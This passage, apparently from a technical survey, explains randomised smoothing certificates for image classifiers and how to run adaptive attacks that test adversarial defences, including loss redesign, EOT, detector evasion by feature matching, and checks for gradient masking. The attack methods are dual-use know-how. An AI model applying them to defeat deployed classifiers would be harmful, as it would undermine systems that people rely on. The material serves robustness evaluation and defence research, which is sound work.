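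Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so their 500 ImageNet images would take about 15 hours. Hardware is now faster, but larger models have used up some of the speed gained. In tests reported in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), certifying an image with 10,000 noisy copies still took 14 seconds.

Some attempts to reduce this computation weaken the proof. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most runs of the network with a formula and report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. The formula treats most of the network as linear around the image. This is a fair approximation for small noise, but at $\sigma=0.25$ the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14. Their confidence limit accounts for the finite number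 of draws from the approximate distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the real network's. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower limit on the real $p_A$, which this method doesn't provide, although Lin and colleagues argue that the certificate remains valid.

### What the proof covers and what actually runs

The theorem applies to $g$, the vote over infinitely many noisy copies. A deployed system votes over a finite number of copies and draws new noise each time, which leaves two gaps between the theorem and the system.

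For each certified image, there is a 0.1% chance that the sampling was unlucky and the stated radius is too large. Errors can also arise when the system classifies the attacked image. In the worked case, a perturbation of length 0.5 may reduce the right label's probability to 61%. The ideal classifier still answers correctly, but a single noisy copy is wrong 39% of the time, a vote of 11 copies up to 22% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 1%. An attacker who can resubmit the image would eventually beat any of these three, whereas a vote of 1,000 copies would practically never fail.

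Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can exploit that too, by pushing the top class's share to just over one half so that the system refuses to answer. On ordinary ImageNet images at $\sigma=0.25$, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1% with 10,000. Predicting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

### How this differs from the defences that failed

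Barrage of Random Transforms and DiffPure also add noise, and sometimes average over several runs. Randomised smoothing differs from them in how its noise, prediction and robustness claim relate to one another.

The proof for randomised smoothing requires Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ at $x$ and at $x+\delta$, because it compares the same noise distribution centred at each point. Nobody has a comparable bound for a random mixture of swirls, crops and JPEG compression. Even letting $\sigma$ depend on the image breaks the proof, since an attacker might change $\sigma$ as well as the label. Sun and colleagues wanted to choose $\sigma$ separately for each image, so they had to prove that the theorem still holds if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region. They then smoothed and certified the network that chooses $\sigma$, and the final radius is the smaller of that network's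 radius and the classifier's.

The claim also applies to the vote, whereas most of the randomised defences answered from a single draw. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, prove that for a single noisy draw, a perturbation of length $\ell$ lowers expected accuracy by at most $2\Phi(\ell/2\sigma)-1$, or 38 points when $\ell=\sigma$. They report over 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a guaranteed 45% at a budget of 0.5, though their theory scales pixel values from $-1$ to 1, where a change of 0.5 is half as large as on a scale from 0 to 1. Voting over many draws can achieve more with the same noise because it turns a 61% chance of the right label on each draw into near certainty.

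Finally, the claimed robustness comes from the proof, not from a failed attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the attack budget. Apart from a small sampling error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under any attack is an upper bound. Someone who doubts a certified figure can check it by recounting the votes over noisy copies of each image, without inventing a better attack.

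The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found accuracy under attack up to 30 points above certified accuracy. Part of that gap comes from using weak attacks, all transferred from another model, and from counting only inputs that the system already classified correctly.

### Denoising first

The guarantee holds for any $f$, but it is only useful if $f$ classifies noisy images correctly. Noise at $\sigma=0.5$ has a standard deviation of about 128 colour levels, and an ordinary classifier has not been trained on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

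Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this by placing a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. They add noise as the theorem requires, rescale the image to suit the diffusion model, remove the noise in a single step, classify the result, and repeat up to 100,000 times. The denoiser and classifier together count as $f$, so the proof applies unchanged. Removing the noise in one step takes less computation than using several and gives better accuracy, probably because each further step adds fresh noise and destroys information about the original. DiffPure also adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model before classification, but no proof covers its robustness figures.

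The table shows certified accuracy, with accuracy on clean images in brackets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 2% (44%) | – | 16% (33%) | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 43% (75%) | 22% (66%) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues | 65.5% (91.2%) | 35.5% (81.5%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

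Carlini and colleagues gave the classifier some extra training to get their CIFAR-10 figures. At the largest radius, an earlier method with specially trained networks did better, certifying 23.4%. Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. Their ImageNet classifier scores 88.6% without smoothing, and this drops by about 6 points at the smallest noise level and nearly 29 at the largest.

Later work has mostly refined this method. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) show that the denoised image equals the original plus $\sigma$ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. They train the classifier on the noise that causes the most damaging errors, and claim new best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports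 a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones but less accurate.

### One noise level for all radii

The table above flatters every method in it, because each figure uses whichever noise level works best at that radius. A real system has to pick one. Sun and colleagues reran the diffusion method on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies per image and compared it with their own system, which chooses among three noise levels:

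| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=0.25$ | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sigma=0.5$ | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| $\sigma=1.0$ | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Sun and colleagues stress their gains over an earlier method that also adapts the noise, but a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 does better than their system in every column except the last, and on ImageNet at every radius they list up to 1.5. The fixed $\sigma$ scores zero at 1.75 partly because 10,000 noisy copies are too few to certify a radius above $3.2\sigma=1.6$.

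The last column matters most for comparison with the other defences, because a radius of 1.75 covers every change of up to 8/255 per value. The best figure in that column is 8.8%. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and no attack could lower that. The smoothed classifier's actual accuracy under attacks of this size may well be far higher than 8.8%, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

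### Why the $\ell_\infty$ norm is so hard

Choosing a better noise distribution can't do much about this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove for a broad class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. With Gaussian noise, the radius already shrinks no faster than that. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, show that for a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget, noise that works for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows with $\sqrt d$, so it eventually obscures the image.

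Cohen and colleagues' partial answer is that larger pictures of the same scene tolerate more noise. If going from 56 to 224 pixels a side allows four times the noise, then $R$ and $\sqrt d$ both grow fourfold and the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same. But Carlini and colleagues used the same three noise levels for both datasets. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only a third of one colour level.

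These results apply to proofs that use no information about $f$ except its class probabilities under noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests collecting more information about the base classifier to get around them.

### What a certificate doesn't tell its user

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same for nearby inputs, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already moved an image deep into the wrong class, the system can certify the wrong label. Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this problem because the tester knows the correct labels and counts only correct predictions. A user of the deployed system doesn't know the correct labels and can't tell from a certificate whether an image has been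 tampered with.

The guarantee also covers only perturbations that are small in the chosen norm. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by a lot, so the rotated image usually lies far outside any certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues' most surprising objection is that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That makes sense for an online service, but a white-box attacker can compute the certificates independently.

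## How an adaptive evaluation is carried out

Most defences have no certificate of robustness, so the evidence for them is only as good as the attacks they have withstood. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which had already passed an adaptive test, and recorded how they developed each attack, including failed attempts. For each defence, they read the paper and then the code, guessed where the defence might be weak, tried the simplest attack that could work, and revised it when it failed. The inventors of twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

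Tramèr and colleagues put simplicity first and sorted the rest of what they learned into six themes. The table counts the defences that each theme applied to:

| Theme | Defences, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defence, or something close to it | 7 |
| Find the important parts and target them | 6 |
| Change the objective to make the attack simpler | 6 |
| Use a consistent loss | 5 |
| Optimise the loss with different methods | 5 |
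| Use a strong adaptive attack for adversarial training | 3 |

No theme applied to more than seven of the thirteen defences, so an evaluator who attacked them all in the same way would have missed about half of the weaknesses.

### Fixing the claim

An evaluation starts with the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues treat as part of the defence because no experiment could contradict the defence's claim without it. The attack must stay within the limits the threat model sets. If a defence claims robustness to $\ell_2$ perturbations, adversarial examples found under an $\ell_\infty$ budget are useful but don't refute that claim. The evaluator should check the limit on the finished image. The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere exceeded its budget because it measured the perturbation from each round separately.

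The threat model should not limit how the attacker searches for adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. For a randomised defence, the threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows about the random draws and, if repeated attempts are possible, how many are allowed.

Some claims of robustness look wrong before anyone runs an attack. One of the thirteen defences, the robust sparse Fourier transform, compresses each image before classifying it. Its inventors reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change any 55 pixels. By the time Tramèr and colleagues examined it, other researchers had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit.

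### Finding the parts that carry the robustness

A complicated defence often depends on one or two of its parts. A generative classifier from 2019 used three networks, computed four terms for each class, averaged over ten random draws and added a detector. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one, a cross-entropy, differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, with 100 draws instead of ten, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

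The detector rejected only 10% to 20% of these adversarial examples, although the attack had ignored it. To evade the detector completely on CIFAR-10, a revised attack made the image's internal features match those of a clean photograph from another class, instead of pushing the image away from its label. Everything the defence computed from those features then looked normal, and the attack always succeeded.

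Removing parts of a defence is another way to find out which ones matter. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing every component meant to provide robustness and attacking what is left. If the remaining model still seems robust, something that was never meant as a defence is probably interfering with the attack.

### Choosing the loss

The loss an attack maximises limits how effective the attack can be. A loss is consistent if the allowed input that maximises it fools the defence whenever any allowed input could. The expected loss of a randomised ensemble is not consistent, which is why adaptive PGD overstated the robustness of boosted adversarial training.

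A detector called *The Odds are Odd* shows how the problem arises. It adds random noise $\eta$ to the input and checks whether the raw class scores $z$ shift. If $y$ is the predicted class and $i$ a rival, the detector flags the input when

$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[z_i(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)\big]+\big(z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big)$$

is too large. The first term is large when noise tends to overturn the prediction, and the second when the model is very confident in it. PGD maximises confidence in a wrong label, so it makes the second term suspiciously large. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops close to the decision boundary, where noise easily overturns the prediction, so it makes the first term large. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduces the first term but leaves the second alone, and the detector still caught most attacks that used it.

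Tramèr and colleagues replaced the loss. They took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2 ,$$

which gives the adversarial image $x'$ ordinary scores for the wrong class. The detector's claimed detection rate at a budget of 8/255 was 71.4%. Under the new attack it fell to 17% with one source of noise and 10% with ten. Adding EOT to the new loss reduced it to 0%, and every adversarial example still fooled the classifier. Averaging over the randomness helped only once the attack had the right objective.

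The loss can also be hard to optimise for numerical reasons. Another defence assigns each image to the nearest of several fixed class centres. The top class scored near 0 and the others near −200, and cross-entropy gives poor gradients when the gaps are that wide. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered the defence's accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Minimising the distance to each wrong centre in turn lowered it below 0.5%.

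### Attacking the whole defence, or a stand-in

If a defence is end-to-end differentiable, the attack should use gradients computed through the whole defence. The original evaluation of the sparse Fourier defence used adversarial examples made for the classifier alone and checked whether compression removed them. Tramèr and colleagues instead applied an existing attack to the classifier and compression together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network, so the defence added no measurable robustness.

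An attack on the whole defence must also average at the right stage. Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the scores. Its inventors attacked it by making several adversarial examples separately and averaging the perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging perturbations that each fail usually produces another that fails. Averaging the gradients at every step of the attack instead reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

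When the full defence is too hard to differentiate, the attacker can build a simpler model that behaves almost the same, attack that model, and test the resulting adversarial examples on the real defence. The two models have to be very similar. Even networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if they start from different random weights, and Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attack that succeeds this rarely can disprove a claim of 80% accuracy but not one of 40%.

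### Raising the effort until accuracy stops falling

Next, the evaluator runs the attack for more steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps, and doubling the steps to see whether success still rises. They also recommend trying several step sizes and at least ten random starting points. The number of steps needed depends on the defence, and they cite one case that needed a million.

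For a randomised defence, evaluators have to vary the number of attack steps and the number of expectation over transformation (EOT) draws per step separately, because an attack with too few draws may stop improving however many steps it takes. Even when more steps and draws no longer improve the attack, a better one may still succeed, as it did against the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

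### Trying different attacks and counting the best one for each input

Running several variants of PGD tests little more than running one, since they tend to fail on the same images. An attack that searches differently may succeed on those images.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This makes the model's scores jump as the input changes, and was designed to make gradients useless to an attacker. Even with 400 steps, PGD found adversarial examples mostly by luck. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many random points near the image, which smooths out the jumps. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone keeps far more accuracy than 0.16%, so adding the defence made the model less robust.

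After several attacks, the evaluator should take the most successful one for each image, not the best attack on average:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_{a}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_j))=y_j\big],$$

where $a$ runs over the attacks. If one attack fools the first half of the images and another fools the second half, each leaves 50% accuracy when reported alone. Counted per image, they leave 0%.

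Taking the worst result over several attacks can understate the accuracy of a random defence. Suppose the model is right on 90% of draws whatever the attacker does. If the evaluator runs five attacks and tests each result on one draw, the model classifies all five correctly only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time, so the defence appears to lose 31 points. The evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the most damaging perturbation on one set of draws and measuring accuracy on new ones.

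### Warning signs of gradient masking

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack works properly. Most of the signs below come from Carlini and colleagues:

| Sign | Why it suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it |
| A larger budget gives fewer successes | Every perturbation allowed before is still allowed |
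| Accuracy stays above chance at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 | The attacker can turn every image into the same grey |
| An attack with no budget fails on some images | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| An attack that uses only scores or labels beats one that uses gradients | A white-box attacker has the scores and labels too |
| Transferred examples beat the direct attack | The direct attacker could submit the same examples |
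| Random noise fools the model where the attack didn't | Adversarial examples common enough to hit by chance should be easy to find |
| An adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence | Knowing the defence should help |
| The loss jumps about from step to step | The gradient isn't predicting what the next step will do |

The fourth sign appeared in a speech-recognition defence that transcribes part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. Its inventors reported that some attacks failed even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the attack, and it succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 when there was no defence.

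Warning signs of masked gradients are less reliable for randomised models. Gradient-free attacks do badly against randomness, so the gradients may be masked even if these attacks do worse than PGD. The absence of warning signs doesn't prove much either. The original evaluation of *The Odds are Odd* had no obvious ones, partly because it reported little except detection rates. Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist mechanically and note that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item on it.

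### Holding the random draw fixed

For random defences, Carlini and colleagues add a simple test in which the evaluator fixes one random draw and uses it both for the attack and for measuring the result. This makes the defence deterministic, so it should be easier to attack. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably broken, and more EOT draws won't fix it. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how far the success rate falls.

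The test assumes that the defence relies on randomness for its robustness. An adversarially trained network with random inputs may resist an attack on a fixed draw because its weights are robust. In that case, the evaluator has to compare the result with the accuracy of the same network without its random parts.

Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed to find out why their attack on the generative classifier sometimes failed. On MNIST, each adversarial example worked on only 90% of random draws. The model also mislabelled unaltered digits on 5% to 10% of draws, so the model's randomness, rather than a weak attack, might have caused the failures. Fixing the seed didn't affect the model's accuracy, and the attack then succeeded on every image.

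### Planting adversarial examples

When an attack finds no adversarial examples, there may be none to find, or the attack may be too weak to find them. To tell which, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the model so that every test image has an adversarial example, then run the same attack on it. They compare this to a software unit test, which checks one component on a case with a known answer.

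Most classifiers consist of a large network $f^*$ that computes features and a final linear layer that turns them into class scores. The test keeps $f^*$, where the defence usually is, and replaces the final layer. For a clean image $x$ and a budget $\epsilon$, it works as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed range around $x$, and label them and $x$ itself 0.
2. Draw one or more random points on the edge of the range, at distance exactly $\epsilon$, and label them 1.
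3. Train a new linear layer $g$ to separate the features of the two groups perfectly. If that isn't possible, skip the image.
4. Attack the new two-class model $g(f^*(\cdot))$, starting from $x$, and record whether the attack finds an allowed point with label 1.

Every point from step 2 is an adversarial example by construction. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so its scores cover the same range as the original's, because very large or small scores can make weak attacks fail. They require a success rate of at least 95%.

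The evaluator can make the test harder by adding more points inside the range or by moving the boundary closer to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues check that the test isn't too easy by running a random search with about as many tries as the attack has steps. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

Of thirteen defences that stronger attacks could break, eleven had original evaluations that failed the test. One of those evaluations was by Sarkar and co-workers, whose attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because of a bug. The network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages, kept updating during the attack and so changed the model. Freezing the layers and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score on the test. The corrected attack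 then cut the real defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

For defences with a detector, the planted examples must also go undetected. Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted version, where the attack must find an example that the detector flags, because an attack that ignores the detector could pass the first version by luck. The original attack on a detector by Yang and co-workers scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

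The unit test passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the inventors of EMPIR, the mixed-precision ensemble, used a working attack but set it to move images away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it could correct the ensemble's existing mistakes. The test can't detect this error because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly. For the other defence, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

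Four attacks failed the test but still broke the defences they targeted. Those results stand, because an adversarial example within the budget counts however it was found. The test is needed when an attack fails to break a defence and somebody wants to use that failure as evidence of robustness. Even then, a pass shows only that the attack can find one artificial kind of adversarial example. A defence with an unusual final layer needs its own version of the test. For the ensemble with error-correcting codes, Zimmermann and colleagues had to train a set of two-class layers.

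### What AutoAttack contains and where it misleads

Many papers use AutoAttack in place of an adaptive attack. The standard version runs four attacks. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on differences between raw scores. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses only the model's output scores.

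The self-adjusting PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set points, it checks how many recent steps raised the loss and whether the highest loss so far has increased. If progress is poor, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss. These decisions all depend on comparing loss values, so noise in the model's output can make them wrong.

AutoAttack's version for randomised models runs only its two forms of PGD, each with 20 EOT draws per step and a single start. It leaves out Square Attack, the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that doesn't need gradients, so a randomised defence that also masks its gradients is tested only with attacks that rely on them.

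Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found out how wrong the result can be. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate. Its output was almost identical to its input. It contained nothing known to mask gradients, yet PGD nearly stopped working. They also built randomised ensembles that pick one of three such models for each query. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of them trained to be robust before the denoiser was added:

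| Model | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% |
| One network with denoiser | 88% | 1% |
| One of three networks at random | 2% | 76% |
| One of three at random, with denoisers | 89% | 74% |

The denoiser stops PGD, and the random choice of network stops Square Attack, which has to compare scores that may come from different networks. Either defence alone leaves the model open to the other attack. A model with both defences resists both attacks, but it isn't robust. The denoiser barely changes the image, so an attacker can leave it out when computing the gradient, which is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This reduced the combined model's accuracy to 3%.

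Boytsov and colleagues got their most extreme result with networks that had some adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255, before they added the denoisers. The ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy at 8/255 under the random version of AutoAttack, strengthened with Square Attack. Accuracy fell to 18.2% when they made adversarial examples on the networks without their denoisers and transferred them to the full defence. With 500 test images, the 99% margins of error are 2.5 and 3.6 points, far too small to explain the gap.

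AutoAttack can work on randomised ensembles when the gradients are sound. Boytsov and colleagues adversarially trained three networks with different architectures and chose among them at random, with no denoisers. The ensemble's accuracy was 64% under plain PGD but 47% under AutoAttack. That was slightly below the networks' average of 52% when PGD attacked each one separately. A high AutoAttack score for a random model could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that its gradients are masked. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random model, but Boytsov and colleagues say it is easy to miss.

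### How much of this can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and the result with the denoisers supports this for fixed attack packages. A package can still break a defence that nobody has adapted it to. One defence in the unit-test study, by Mustafa and co-workers, had 32.32% accuracy under its inventors' PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoAttack's version of PGD and 0.71% under FAB. Successful attacks like these are reliable evidence because anyone can check the adversarial examples, but when an attack fails, a person has to explain why.

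Much of the checking is easy to automate, including the unit test, the plots of success against steps and budget, and the image-by-image comparisons of attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues read the code themselves, worked out which part mattered and wrote a new loss for it. They argued that no fixed strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences. That doesn't rule out a program that can read each defence's code and write a different attack for it.

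Any such program would help because too few people re-test defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that ten papers proposed defences for every one that re-tested them. In the 2018 study of nine defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them, so Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defence to release their code and the exact trained models they tested.

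### Applying the checks to a claim from 2026

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, compared with 75.28% for the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. They estimate that their method needs 358 times less computation to train than the leading adversarially trained networks.

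The method, oscillatory predictive learning, uses a network whose units are points on a circle. Each unit starts at a random position, and the input and neighbouring units move it around the circle over several steps. Habibi and colleagues suggest that a perturbation affecting only some of the units has little effect because their neighbours bring them back into alignment. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Its training includes no adversarial examples.

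They report more tests than many papers do:

| Test on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack for random models, 20 draws | 76.63% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Several results support the evaluation. The AutoAttack figure is an average over five separately trained networks, with a standard deviation of only 0.76 points. Accuracy under PGD, with five restarts and five draws per step, had almost levelled off by 100 steps. When the units move on a sphere in four dimensions instead of a circle, clean accuracy rises to 92.06%, but accuracy under the same attack is 0.03%. The attack code therefore works on a closely related defence, though the gradients could still be worse in the circular version.

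Transferred examples, made on an unrelated network, lowered accuracy more than any white-box attack, so the white-box attacks missed adversarial examples that exist. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the measured accuracy. Transfer was also the stronger attack under the $\ell_2$ norm at a budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 78.52% under transfer and 82.11% under PGD. Without the predictive pre-training, AutoAttack lowered the oscillating network's accuracy more than transfer did, as expected, to 64.98% compared with 67.05%. Pre-training added nearly 12 points against AutoAttack but less than 4 against transferred examples. It may have made the network more robust and also harder to attack with gradients.

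Habibi and colleagues count it as a good sign that Square Attack did worse than AutoAttack, but the ensembles with denoisers show that this is weak evidence for a random model. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version without random starting positions, which kept 76.81%, so randomness is probably not what protects the network. Since they attribute its robustness to the oscillators, this result doesn't show that the attack is broken. The version without random starting positions would be easier to test, because Square Attack would face no noise and an evaluator could run all four parts of the standard AutoAttack.

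The paper doesn't report a range of perturbation budgets, an attack with unlimited perturbation, a unit test or the effect of more EOT draws. It also doesn't report accuracy under the best attack for each image. For AutoAttack and the transferred examples combined, that accuracy would be between about 60%, if they overlapped only on images the network already got wrong, and about 71%, if they overlapped as much as possible. A transfer attack from a more similar model, such as another oscillating network, might succeed more often than one from a ResNet-50.

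The appendix lists two training runs with identical settings, one with 75.85% robust accuracy and the other with 30.13%, which may be a misprint or a sign that training is unstable. The claimed lead of 5 points over earlier random defences relies on DiffPure's original figure of 71.29%, which later attacks reduced to 45.83%. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing new defences with old ones by their accuracy under the strongest known attack. By that standard the lead could be much larger than 5 points, but only if the new defence keeps its accuracy under an attack designed for it.
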